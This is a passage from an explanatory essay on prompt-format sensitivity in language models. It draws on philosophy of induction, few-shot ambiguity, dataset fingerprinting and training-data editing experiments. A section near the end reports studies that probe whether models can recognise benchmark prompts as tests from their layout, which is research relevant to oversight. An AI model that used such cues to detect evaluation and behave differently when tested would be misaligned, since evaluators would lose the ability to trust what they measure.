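4. Bound how often that happens. The probability of such a sequence is at most c₂ⁿ, where c₂ is the upper limit on the chance of moving to a delimiter. If c₂ is 0.2 and n is 5, this is 0.00032, so the average loss rises by at most 0.00007 bits per sequence. With ten examples, the increase is about 0.00000002 bits.

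For any increase in loss, however small, a model can be altered so that it answers some sufficiently long prompt wrongly while its loss rises by no more than that amount. The result is limited, because each altered model fails at only one particular number of examples and nothing in the proof suggests that training would find it. Models do learn from examples, and Reizinger and colleagues conclude that something besides low loss must explain why.

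The same construction would work for a single format. One could alter a good predictor so that it answered correctly when the prompt used colons and wrongly when it used some rare separator, and its loss would hardly change. Proofs about the ideal predictor therefore don't carry over to a model that is close to it, at least for prompts that are rare as a group.

### Capitals or largest cities

Even a prompt that a model has no trouble continuing may not show what its writer wants. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, give this example:

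```
Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?
```

The prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, United States →" fits at least two tasks, because Tokyo and Paris are both capitals and largest cities. The answer is Washington if the task is to name the capital and New York if it is to name the largest city. Adding Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul would rule out capitals, since those are Canberra and Ankara. But the examples would still fit "name the best-known city", which for Brazil might give Rio de Janeiro instead of São Paulo.

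More examples help only if they distinguish the tasks. Suppose the capital is also the largest city in 70% of countries. Two countries chosen at random would then fit both tasks 49% of the time, and ten would do so only 3% of the time. But people don't choose examples at random. Someone who listed only countries like Egypt and Peru, where the capital is also the largest city, could give many examples without showing which task they meant.

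Tong and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguous examples on two Qwen models. The models had to name a sport associated with a country, or a person associated with a company. Some prompts used examples that pointed to one rule, and others used examples that several rules could explain. With eight examples, the larger model gave the expected sport 60% of the time after clear examples and 20% after ambiguous ones. For people, the figures were 85% and 65%. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that clear examples help a model identify the task. But they scored the answers against a single intended rule, so some answers marked wrong after ambiguous examples may have been right under another rule that fitted the examples equally well.

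In such cases, formatting can be legitimate evidence of which task is meant. If lists with arrows usually gave capitals and lists with colons usually gave largest cities, a person who knew this would also answer differently in the two formats. But this justifies different answers only when the words leave the task open. The prompts that Sclar and colleagues tested began with a written instruction, which stayed the same in every format except where it had to name the list markers. When a colon lowers accuracy to 4% on a task that the instruction describes, it is hard to believe that the colon indicated a different task.

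### Grue and quus

Philosophers have long studied how the same examples can fit more than one rule. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for the rest. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the question of why the evidence should support one prediction and not the other.

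Tasks of this kind are easy to invent. "Give the capital if the country's name begins with a letter before U, and otherwise the largest city" fits Japan and France but gives New York for the USA. Goodman argued that we can't reject such rules merely for being complicated, because complexity depends on vocabulary. Someone whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" (its counterpart with the colours exchanged) would have to mention a date to define "green".

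Mészáros and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they ask what an ideal predictor should do with an impossible prompt. Their answer is a weighted average over every computable process i that could have produced the training text D:

prediction(y | z) = Σᵢ w(i | D) × pᵢ(y | z)

For text that can occur, the initial weights hardly matter once there is enough data. For impossible prompts they always matter, because processes can agree on all possible text and still differ after abaa. Mészáros and colleagues therefore give more weight to processes with shorter programs. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. (Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which can still be enough to reverse a close ranking.)

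Goodman's own solution was that people predict with "green" rather than "grue" because they have often used "green" in past predictions and hardly ever used "grue". A language model has a similar record of past usage, since its training text presumably contains many lists of capitals and almost none that switch rules at the letter U.

The capitals example is easier to resolve than Goodman's riddle because one more example, or the word "capital", would separate the two tasks, whereas no emerald examined before the date can separate green from grue. The full riddle applies to the training text as a whole, which is also a finite collection of examples. Models that fit all of it may still predict different continuations for a prompt unlike anything in it.

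Saul Kripke raised a related problem about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Her answers so far fit both addition and "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she says 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her past makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that agrees with what she meant by "plus". Her having always been disposed to answer 125 doesn't settle the question, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition doesn't determine what she ought to say.

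A language model's weights determine the probabilities it gives after any prompt, but not which answer is correct. A prompt can use even a familiar symbol like × to mean addition. Tong and colleagues gave a large Qwen model three-digit problems in which × stood between the numbers and the example answers were sums. The output was highly sensitive to the sign at first, but this sensitivity gradually fell as they increased the number of examples to 50. When they instead chose the wrong sign for each example at random from three, the sensitivity grew with the number of examples.

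The comparison with Kripke fails for the user. His sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what a speaker meant, but someone who types "USA →" normally knows whether she wants the capital and can say so. The prompt just didn't include that information. The sceptic would raise the same doubt about her explanation, but she can write a clearer prompt without refuting him.

### A posterior over tasks

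One reply is that a prompt doesn't have to single out a task. Given a model of how people produce text, each task has a definite posterior probability, and the best prediction is the same weighted sum as before, taken over tasks instead of sources.

Suppose that lists of capitals are nine times as common as lists of largest cities, and that the examples of Japan and France are equally likely in both. The probability of Washington is then 0.9. If the prompt's format is 12 times as common in lists of largest cities as in lists of capitals, the odds change from 9:1 to 9:12, and the probability of Washington falls to 0.43. The prompt is still ambiguous, but the best prediction is definite in both formats.

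Calculating the posterior takes a good deal of information, though, including how often people who write lists get them wrong. If the prompt, in a neutral format, also contained Australia → Sydney and nobody ever made mistakes, this pair would rule out capitals. If 2% of lists of capitals wrongly gave Sydney and nearly all lists of largest cities gave it correctly, capitals would keep a probability of about 0.15.

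Tong and colleagues prove that, under such a model of text, the prompt's template quickly stops mattering much to an ideal predictor as examples are added. Changing the template alters the probability of an answer by at most 2βe^(−αN), where N is the number of examples and α and β are positive constants. They assume a finite list of tasks, each with a nonzero prior probability. They also assume that the examples are drawn at random and that any two tasks differ in the examples they generate. Naming capitals and naming largest cities differ in this way, because random draws would sometimes include Australia, whose capital is not its largest city. Hand-picked countries are not random draws, so they violate the proof's assumptions.

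For a trained model, the bound has a second term, twice the average gap between that model and the ideal predictor. This term doesn't shrink as N grows. The altered models that Reizinger and colleagues construct have such a gap, since they differ from the ideal predictor, but only on prompts too rare to affect the training loss.

This posterior, like the one over sources, describes what writers of similar text were doing, which may not be what a particular user wants. Some theorists avoid this difficulty by assuming that each prompt has a correct distribution. Hu and colleagues, for example, assume an ideal predictor for "the task associated with the prompt".

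The text doesn't determine the list of tasks either. One could replace the two tasks, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, with a single task, "name an important city", for which people say Washington 90% of the time and New York 10%. Both descriptions give the same prediction for this prompt. Longer texts can distinguish them, because under the two-task description a list that continues with Washington will probably give Canberra for Australia. But many different sets of tasks could reproduce even those longer patterns.

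Critics have raised the same objection to the simulator picture. Writing a model's output as a weighted sum of simulated processes doesn't show that the model contains those processes, since one can write any distribution as a mixture, if only a trivial one. The formula might describe the text, the people who produced it or the inside of the network, and each claim needs its own evidence. It could also hold for one model and not for another. Andreas's experiment with an artificial encyclopedia is evidence only about the inside of a small network. Even if a large model had such a structure, its parts might not deserve to be called simulations.

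### A task as an average over prompts

Another response is to define a task by many prompts instead of one. In the June 2023 post that reported a jump in MMLU scores from using (A) instead of A, Aghajanyan proposed that evaluating a task requires "marginalizing across all prompts that describe the task". Under this proposal, a model's ability is its average result over many prompts, so a detail such as a colon in one prompt has little effect on the result.

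Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, turned this idea into a practical method. Let Y_ij be 1 if the model answers question j correctly in template i, and 0 if it doesn't. With J questions, the score for a template is

S_i = (1/J) Σ_j Y_ij

They estimate the whole distribution of these scores, which gives the average and any percentile. They suggest treating the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what someone unfamiliar with prompt writing might get.

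Asking every question in every template takes a lot of compute, so "Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs" tests a small sample of question-template pairs and estimates the rest with a model from educational testing. In the simplest version, each template has a number θ_i for how well it works, each question has a number β_j for its difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − β_j))). For 100 templates on MMLU, this gives accurate percentiles of performance across templates with only as many queries as two ordinary evaluations.

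The method needs an answer key before it can start, because without one there is no Y_ij. It therefore measures how well a model does a task that someone has already defined. One could try to define the task itself by averaging the model's probabilities over templates:

p_avg(y | x) = Σ_i w_i × q(y | template i filled with x)

This definition gives a definite distribution but makes the task depend on the model. If a model outputs "Sydney" as the capital of Australia in every format, then Sydney is the correct answer under this definition.

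Someone also has to choose the prompts. They must already know what the task is to decide whether a prompt describes it, and the prompt with Japan and France describes at least two tasks. They also can't include every suitable prompt with equal weight, because there is no limit to how many they could write. Maia Polo and colleagues take the pool of templates as given and weight each one equally. In Sclar and colleagues' grammar, the user supplies the permitted separators, spaces and casings.

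This choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a model scores 80% with each of eight common templates and 40% with each of two unusual ones.

| Set of templates and weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| All ten, counted equally | 72.0% |
| All ten, weighted by use, if people use the odd ones 1% of the time | 79.6% |
| Eight more odd templates added, all counted equally | 57.8% |

The 5th percentile has the same problem. It describes the worst templates in the pool, and inexperienced users may write such templates more or less often than they appear there.

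*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares using the score from a single template with taking the mean or maximum score across templates. The maximum is useful for finding out what a model can do when the prompt suits it, while the mean is closer to what a user with no preferred format would get.

An average over prompts may also fail to give a clear answer to an individual question. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that grade other models' outputs, using five syntactic variants of each grading prompt. When more than two verdicts were possible, 41% of cases had no majority verdict across the five variants. Averaging the five results doesn't show which verdict the prompt calls for.

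A company that runs a chatbot could draw its templates from its users' messages, in proportion to how often each template occurs. It would then have a reason for the weight it gives each one, although it would need different weights for a different group of users.

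## Whether formatting marks the source of a text, and whether models use it so

The evidence argument depends on two claims that its proofs don't establish: that formatting carries information about the source that the words don't, and that a trained model uses that information to predict what comes next.

### Telling one web dataset from another

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Several groups have turned it into training datasets by similar steps, extracting the text of each page, discarding pages that are very short or in the wrong language, and removing duplicates. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested whether a classifier could still tell these datasets apart. They fine-tuned a small language model with 160 million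 weights to identify which dataset a text came from, then tested it on thousands of new texts.

With two of these datasets, C4 and FineWeb, the classifier was right 87.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two machine-learning researchers who tried the same task averaged 63%. (They had seen only a few examples from each dataset, while the classifier had trained on 320 million tokens.)

To find out what the classifier was using, Mansour and Heckel altered the texts and retrained it on each version. In one version, software removed all line breaks, list markers and extra spaces. In three others, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts under different instructions. They also tried a simpler method that uses only how often each word occurs.

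| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten, with no instruction about format | 79.5% |
| Original words, with line breaks and list markers removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten, with formatting discouraged | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Removing the layout from the original text lowered the classifier's score by 15.0 points, and discouraging formatting in GPT-4o-mini's rewrites lowered it by 13.5. Rewriting the words had a smaller effect, lowering the score by 7.9 points with layout and 6.4 without it. For this pair of datasets, layout helped the classifier about twice as much as exact wording did, and it helped even when the classifier also had the words.

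These comparisons don't fully isolate formatting. The software deleted the numbers in numbered lists, which are arguably content, and it left capitals, commas and colons in place, so some of the remaining 72.4% may still come from surface formatting. A rewriter that avoids lists has to turn their items into sentences, which changes the words. The classifier was given whole texts, typically hundreds of tokens long, whereas a prompt may contain only a single colon.

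Formatting can also come from the software that extracted the text rather than from the people who wrote it. In DCLM-Baseline, another of the datasets, this software very often put blank lines between sentences. The same page could appear in two datasets with different line breaks, and its claims would be equally reliable in both. The experiment is good evidence that sources differ in formatting, but it doesn't show that sources with different formatting also differ in how likely a correct answer is.

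### What the source is worth to a predictor

Another experiment by Mansour and Heckel bears on whether these datasets differ in which tokens come next. They trained small language models on 3.2 billion tokens each, some on a single dataset and one on an equal mixture of all seven datasets in their study. They then measured each model's perplexity on new texts. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average log loss in bits per token, so lower is better.

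| Test texts | Trained on C4 | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on DCLM | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| DCLM | 54.8 | 53.1 | 32.3 | 33.4 |

On FineWeb texts, the loss of the model trained on C4 is 0.19 bits per token higher than that of the model trained on FineWeb. On DCLM texts, it is 0.76 bits per token higher than that of the DCLM model, though some of that gap must come from the C4 model giving too little probability to the blank lines. Part of each gap may also come from subjects that were rare in a model's training data, rather than from differences in how the same words continue in each dataset.

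The model trained on the mixture is within 0.05 bits per token of the DCLM model on DCLM texts, although only a seventh of its training text came from DCLM. We would expect this if the model infers what kind of text it has been given and adjusts its predictions. But varied training text may help in other ways, and Mansour and Heckel didn't examine how the model achieves this.

These figures also put a limit on how much formatting can be worth as evidence of the source. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from C4 or FineWeb, and that formatting bears on the other words only by indicating which. With S for the dataset and Y for the whole of the remaining text,

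I(Y; F | C) ≤ I(S; F | C) ≤ H(S | C) ≤ 1 bit

Uncertainty about the dataset is only one bit, so resolving it can't reduce the total loss by more than one bit, however long the text is. With a thousand equally likely sources, the limit would be about ten bits. The FineWeb model's total loss on a FineWeb text of average length, 700 tokens, is roughly 3,600 bits.

A model that kept making C4's predictions throughout that text would lose about 130 bits, so training strongly rewards adapting to the source. Identifying the source from the layout at the start, instead of from the words a little later, saves at most a few bits. That saving falls mostly on the first tokens after the format appears, when there are few words to judge from. A model given a short test prompt is in much the same position.

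### Recognising authors

Punctuation can identify an author even without the words. In *Pull out all the stops*, Alexandra Darmon and colleagues reduced thousands of books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright texts, to measurements of their punctuation, including how often each mark occurs, which marks follow which, and how many words separate them. Neural networks trained on these measurements recognised authors and genres well above chance. But the measurements came from whole books, which contain thousands of punctuation marks, so the results are no evidence that a few marks would be enough.

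Mansour and Heckel ran a comparable test on chatbots. They gave seven assistants the same prompts, which kept the topic roughly constant, and trained a classifier to tell which of two assistants had written an answer. The classifier did well on every pair except GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, where it was wrong 48.7% of the time. A much larger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time on that pair. Mansour and Heckel suspect that DeepSeek's developers had trained their model on GPT-4o's answers to some of these prompts.

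They had no direct evidence of this, but they showed that such training would have that kind of effect. The larger classifier could distinguish a Qwen model from GPT-4o with 97.4% accuracy. After they fine-tuned the Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts, the accuracy on new prompts fell to 79.8%. Changing the training text changed the output, so the style evidently came from the training text. However, the classifier used everything in the answers, so the experiment doesn't separate layout from vocabulary.

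### Sources in the text that models write

A model trained on one dataset also reproduces that dataset's patterns. Mansour and Heckel took three published base models, each trained on a different web dataset, and had them generate texts from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.2% of these texts to the correct dataset, almost the same as its 89.8% on real texts. Each model had learned from only one dataset, so it had no source to infer.

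More relevant evidence comes from two models trained on SlimPajama, a collection that combines books, Wikipedia, computer code and other sources in known proportions. Mansour and Heckel started each model with one random token, collected 2,048 texts and used a classifier to label them by source. The shares were close to the proportions in training, except that the classifier labelled some Common Crawl text as C4, which is part of Common Crawl. One of the models was trained on only four of the seven sources, and almost none of its texts resembled research papers from the arXiv repository or posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, both of which were absent from its training.

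The weighted sum over sources predicts this result. A single token is weak evidence of the source, so the posterior over sources should stay near each source's share of the training text. A model that wrote everything in one average style would be unlikely to match these proportions. The experiment doesn't show which cues keep a text within one source after it has begun, and formatting is only one candidate.

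### A blank line before the answer

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* provides the most direct evidence on whether a model uses layout in this way. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Olmo-3-7B, a base model whose training text is public, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Their prompt ended with a reminder about where to put the answer, without a final full stop. Olmo usually began by adding the full stop, as expected of a program that continues documents. It then started a new line or, after a blank line, a new paragraph.

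Wang and colleagues wrote the first tokens of the answer themselves and let the model continue, without changing its weights. With a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", the text at that point looked like this:

```
Remember to put your answer on its own line after "Answer:".

Okay
```

Accuracy rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics scored 75%. The opening contains no hint about how to solve the problem, but the answers that follow it usually work through the problem at length and check the result. Phrases such as "let me check" appear in 97% of these answers, compared with 5% of answers that open a new paragraph with "To".

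Wang and colleagues found this opening by listing openings that the model was already likely to produce and choosing the one after which its sampled answers agreed most often. The same procedure produced "Alright," for the base model Qwen3-14B and raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%.

Length alone doesn't explain the effect. The average answer grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced answers about twice as long again and scored below the model with no supplied opening. When Wang and colleagues cut all answers off at the same length, "Okay" still gave better results at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

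The experiment is limited as evidence about prompt formatting because its cue comes at the start of the answer, not in the prompt, and combines a word with a piece of layout. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the word and the layout separately, with four answers per problem.

| Opening supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5% |
| "Okay" on the same line | 74.9% |
| Full stop and one line break | 26.2% |
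| Full stop, one line break, "Okay" | 70.6% |
| Full stop and blank line | 76.6% |
| Full stop, blank line, "Okay" | 76.9% |

Results with a single line break and with a blank line differ by 50 points, though the words supplied are the same. This effect of pure layout on a base model is as large as many of the extreme cases in Sclar and colleagues' tests, and the way Olmo continues after each break offers a good explanation. When Olmo generates a paragraph break itself, it continues with "Okay" 95% of the time. After a single line break, its most common next words are "Answer" and "Problem", and responses that begin with them are right only 14% and 1% of the time, respectively.

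The layout thus seems to work mainly by making certain first words likely. When Wang and colleagues followed the blank line with a random word or fragment, accuracy fell to between 33% and 47% in five trials. When they supplied "Okay" after the less favourable single line break, accuracy recovered to 70.6%. The word is stronger evidence of what comes next than the line break is, and outweighs it when the two conflict.

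The same data illustrate the difference between observing a format and setting one. Among answers for which the model chose its own opening, those that began with a blank line were right 71.6% of the time and those with a single line break 24.8%. When Wang and colleagues imposed these openings, the figures were 76.6% and 26.2%. The near match is no surprise, since the model receives only tokens. (The small differences can arise because the model prefers different openings on different problems.)

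Reinforcement learning appears to have improved this model largely by changing how it begins. It raised the probability of the full opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued from an opening written by the trained model, while the trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued from one written by the base model.

### Changing the training text

To find out why "Okay" leads to careful reasoning, Wang and colleagues examined Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of predictive training on a smaller, selected mixture of text. The mixture includes nearly 150,000 synthetic reasoning traces, which are solutions written by other models that think aloud before answering. Of these traces, 83% begin with "Okay". This correlation doesn't show that the traces cause the effect, so Wang and colleagues edited them and trained the model again.

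They repeated the first 10 billion tokens of mid-training three times, from the same starting point and with the texts in the same order. One run used the original mixture. For the "rename" mixture, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. For the "redirect" mixture, they made the same replacement and also changed "Question:" at the start of a paragraph to "Okay," in a collection of short question-and-answer documents. They then measured accuracy on MATH-500 with each word placed after a full stop and a blank line.

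| Opening word | Original mixture | Rename | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

After the renaming, "Chicken" worked almost exactly as well as "Okay". On one algebra problem, the model trained on the original mixture responded to "Chicken" by inventing a puzzle about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the renamed mixture wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. The word kept its ordinary sense elsewhere, and the second model still continued "A chicken is a" with "bird".

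The redirect result supports the evidence argument more strongly. "Okay" now opened short questions in the training text, and the model's accuracy after it fell almost to zero. On the same algebra problem, the model wrote an unrelated question about solving a different equation and answered that instead. It could still do the algebra, since it solved the problem correctly after "Chicken", but "Okay" had become evidence of a different kind of document, which the model then produced.

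The rise from 2.4% to 37.2% overstates what the association added, because "Chicken" lowered the score before the edits. The renamed model scored 23.3% with no word supplied, so a fairer estimate of the gain is 14 points. The edits had also raised that no-word score from 13.8%, so they changed more than one association, and Wang and colleagues didn't establish why it rose. But the main effect also appeared in other runs. After the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training with the renaming, the model scored 76.9% with "Chicken", compared with 18.2% for the unedited model at the same stage. Similar edits to "Alright" and "Duck" had similar results, as did edits to the training text of another model, SmolLM3-3B.

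A simple count of which words open which documents doesn't explain two of the results. "Okay" still worked after Wang and colleagues had removed it from mid-training. Its probability as an opening fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, but when they supplied the word, the model continued much as before. "Okay" had already helped before mid-training, so the model probably kept an association from earlier text until the redirect gave it a conflicting one. "Hmm" opens only 13 of the traces, yet it worked as well as "Okay". It may be even rarer at the start of other documents, in which case it would still be good evidence of a trace. Or the model may have applied to "Hmm" what it learned about other words that people use when they think aloud, even though it had hardly seen "Hmm" in that position.

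In one edit, Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text, then compared "Think step by step" with "Think duck duck goose" as instructions. Results rose from 6.4% to 16.5% with the nonsense instruction and from 12.2% to 14.9% with the ordinary one. So the same kind of learning can make a phrase in a prompt affect the results, although the differences are much smaller here and the edit again changed words rather than formatting.

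### One word after two boundaries

All of these edits changed words, but one result from SmolLM3 shows that the formatting around a word can determine what the word indicates. In that model's training text, reasoning traces follow a tag that marks the start of the model's thinking, and most of them begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "Okay" with "Chicken" in the traces and replaced "Question:" with "Okay" at the start of paragraphs.

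The trained model then scored 2.4% when "Okay" followed a blank line and 25.0% when it followed the tag. "Chicken" scored about 25% in both positions. The model had learned from the edit that "Okay" at the start of an ordinary paragraph introduces a question, but it didn't apply this to "Okay" after the tag. Its prediction depended on the combination of word and format, as in the earlier p(Y | C, F), so a fixed weight for the word couldn't reproduce it. However, a thinking tag is much more conspicuous than a colon, and developers use it specifically to introduce reasoning.

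The effect of a cue also depends on how much text comes before it. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo's answers. Accuracy was about 70% with the word in the first or second paragraph, 23 to 30% with it in the third to sixth, and 38% without it. If the word acts as evidence about the kind of document, it should have less effect after a few paragraphs of a different kind of solution, because they would already make the kind of document fairly clear. This could partly explain the pattern, but it doesn't explain why the later insertions lowered accuracy.

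Solved examples should weaken the cue for the same reason, since an ideal predictor given four short textbook solutions would predict a fifth. They did in SmolLM3, where the selected opening raised accuracy from 19% to 51% with a bare problem but made no difference after four worked examples. For Olmo-3-7B, the gain was 36 points without the examples and still 29 points with them, and for the larger Olmo-3-32B it was 43 points. A word so close to the continuation may be much stronger evidence than text further back, but these models may also give it too much weight.

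Models trained on different text respond to different cues, as expected. None of the openings Wang and colleagues tried helped Llama-3.1-8B appreciably. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already had extra training on mathematics, did slightly worse with "Okay". The strong effects in Olmo may depend on the unusually uniform openings of its synthetic traces. Human-written text is less regular, so its cues are presumably weaker.

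### Comparing internal states with kinds of document

The editing experiments show that a cue's effect comes from training text, but not that the model represents a kind of document and uses that representation to choose a continuation. A direct link from "Okay" to "let's see" would produce some of the same behaviour. To look for such a representation, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal states while it wrote answers with its states while it read training documents.

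They collected about 48,000 states from some 12,700 documents in eight groups, including reasoning traces, expository mathematics, short question-and-answer texts, code and web pages. All the states came from layer 24 of the model's 32 layers. For each state during an answer, they found the ten most similar states in this collection and counted how many came from each group.

The openings shifted these counts in the expected directions. "Okay" moved the model's states towards reasoning traces, "To" towards expository mathematics, and "Answer" towards short questions and answers. The data edits also raised the share of nearest states after "Chicken" that came from reasoning traces, from 36% with the original mixture to 79% with the renamed one, about the same as for "Okay".

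Some of this similarity is bound to be superficial, because states at the word "Okay" will resemble each other. The states at later tokens are more informative. In the model's answers to mathematics problems, 255 tokens after a paragraph opened with "Okay", 77% of the nearest states still came from reasoning traces. In web pages with a paragraph that opened the same way, the share was 79% at the word itself but fell to 5% within eight tokens. The next few words evidently made it clear that these were not reasoning traces, and the model's state changed accordingly, as a posterior over sources should.

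But this similarity is only a correlation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The opening "Problem" moved the model's states towards documents about how to approach problems, and the resulting answers restated the task and listed the steps but seldom carried them out. Only 6.3% were correct. A state that resembles a type of document needn't produce an answer as reliable as that document, although in this case the model may have imitated the documents faithfully. To show that the resemblance affects the answer, researchers would have to move the internal state directly towards one group of documents, while keeping the text the same, and see whether the answer changed.

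### Labelling the source outright

Wang and colleagues turned "chicken" into a label for a kind of document by editing text, but developers can also label documents openly. Wang and colleagues note that an early model called CTRL learned from text that began with labels such as "Wikipedia". Users could then supply a label to control what the model wrote. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each page's web address before its text for most of training, then left the addresses out at the end so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched the test results of ordinary training while using a third less data. Giving the model an invented address that suggested a quiz site improved its answers to general-knowledge questions.

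These results support the premise that a text's source affects what comes next, which the dataset classifiers leave open, since a web address would otherwise be useless to a model. However, the results concern explicit labels, and a colon is at best a very noisy label of source. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels did better than models trained without them when a later, unlabelled prompt was long enough to reveal the kind of text, but worse when the prompt was short.

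### Benchmark layout as a sign of a test

Benchmarks are also a source of text, and their layout is distinctive. Several groups have trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state, to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. Because test prompts usually look like tests, a probe could succeed by detecting the format alone, so high accuracy does not by itself show that the model represents being tested.

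In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a two-by-two design that separated a prompt's format (benchmark or casual) from whether it was a test or an ordinary request. The test prompts in benchmark format came from three standard benchmarks, and those in casual format were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The ordinary prompts were requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, some of which another model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. She trained one probe only on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual requests, and another on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label.

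| Prompts | Labelled "test" by the usual probe | Labelled "test" by the probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue benchmark, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the layout. Rewriting the same requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it, so it wasn't responding to style in general. Its mistake on the reformatted requests is another case of treating a deliberately set format as a natural clue.

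The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova takes it as a sign that the model's internal state also contains information about the context of use. But all the casual test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, so a probe could label them perfectly by recognising that dataset. The study also covers only one model, which had already been post-trained.

A probe can find information in a model's state that the model itself may not use. The same is true of the classifier that Sclar and colleagues used to identify prompt formats. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models' own use of format more directly by having them classify prompts as test or ordinary. On Devbunova's prompts, the best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of 0.622. This is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly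 chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ordinary chat transcripts, where format and context are correlated, the best model had reached 0.714.

Several models that had done fairly well on the transcripts were at chance on Devbunova's prompts. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491. Nayan and colleagues report that these two recognised more than 90% of benchmark questions as tests but correctly classified almost none of the user requests in benchmark format. Layout affected the models' inferences about where a prompt came from, and a change of layout can easily mislead them. However, the models had been asked to judge the source, and they might not make the same judgement when someone just asks them a question.

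### Which links rest on experiments

Some links in the evidence argument must be causal, while others need only be correlations. The claim that sources differ in formatting is about correlation, and Mansour and Heckel's classifiers are enough to establish it for web datasets. A blank line can be useful to a predictor whether the writer or the extraction software put it there, as long as it occurs more often with one source than another. None of these studies has causal or correlational evidence for the more specific claim that everyday choices, such as a colon after "Question", separate reliable documents from unreliable ones.

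The claims about models need causal evidence, and two of them have good causal evidence. Supplying a blank line instead of a single line break changes what Olmo writes and how often it is right. Editing the training text changes what a cue does, in the direction the edited documents would suggest. The evidence is weakest for the claim that a model gets from the cue to the continuation by inferring a kind of document. That evidence consists of similar internal states, successful probes and a few patterns that a posterior over sources would explain. These are correlations, even where an experimenter produced them by editing the data.

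None of these studies tested the whole argument with formatting alone. Wang and colleagues changed words in the training text but not its layout. A direct test would keep every word and swap the line breaks, so that reasoning traces followed a single line break and short answers followed a blank line. If the blank line's 50-point advantage then reversed, that would show that a model can learn from its training text to use layout alone to predict what comes next.

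## How much of the measured sensitivity is sound inference

The experiments with Olmo show that a base model can learn from its training text to respond to a cue, but it may still give the cue too much or too little weight. Similarly, a doctor who knows that spots can mean measles may still diagnose measles too often.

A model weighs formatting correctly when its probabilities match p(Y | C, F), the frequencies of continuations in its training text given the words and the formatting. Researchers can rarely check this directly, because most prompts are too rare to count what follows them. But they can test some of what we would expect to see if a model weighed formatting correctly.

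1. The effect of a format fades as the prompt gains solved examples, because the examples identify the source and the task on their own.
2. Models trained on similar text agree about which formats help.
3. Formats that are common in training text do better than rare ones.
4. When the order of a set of observations carries no information, the model's predictions have the martingale property, which means that its average forecast doesn't drift as it looks further ahead.

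Format sensitivity may also have causes unrelated to inference, such as the way researchers score answers or the way a tokenizer cuts up text.

### More solved examples

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why, as Tong and colleagues proved in March 2026, a template's influence on an ideal predictor decays exponentially with the number of solved examples. For a wrong task t and the right task t*, the odds after N examples are

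odds(t : t*) = π(t)/π(t*) × p(i | t)/p(i | t*) × Πⱼ p(xⱼ, yⱼ | t)/p(xⱼ, yⱼ | t*)

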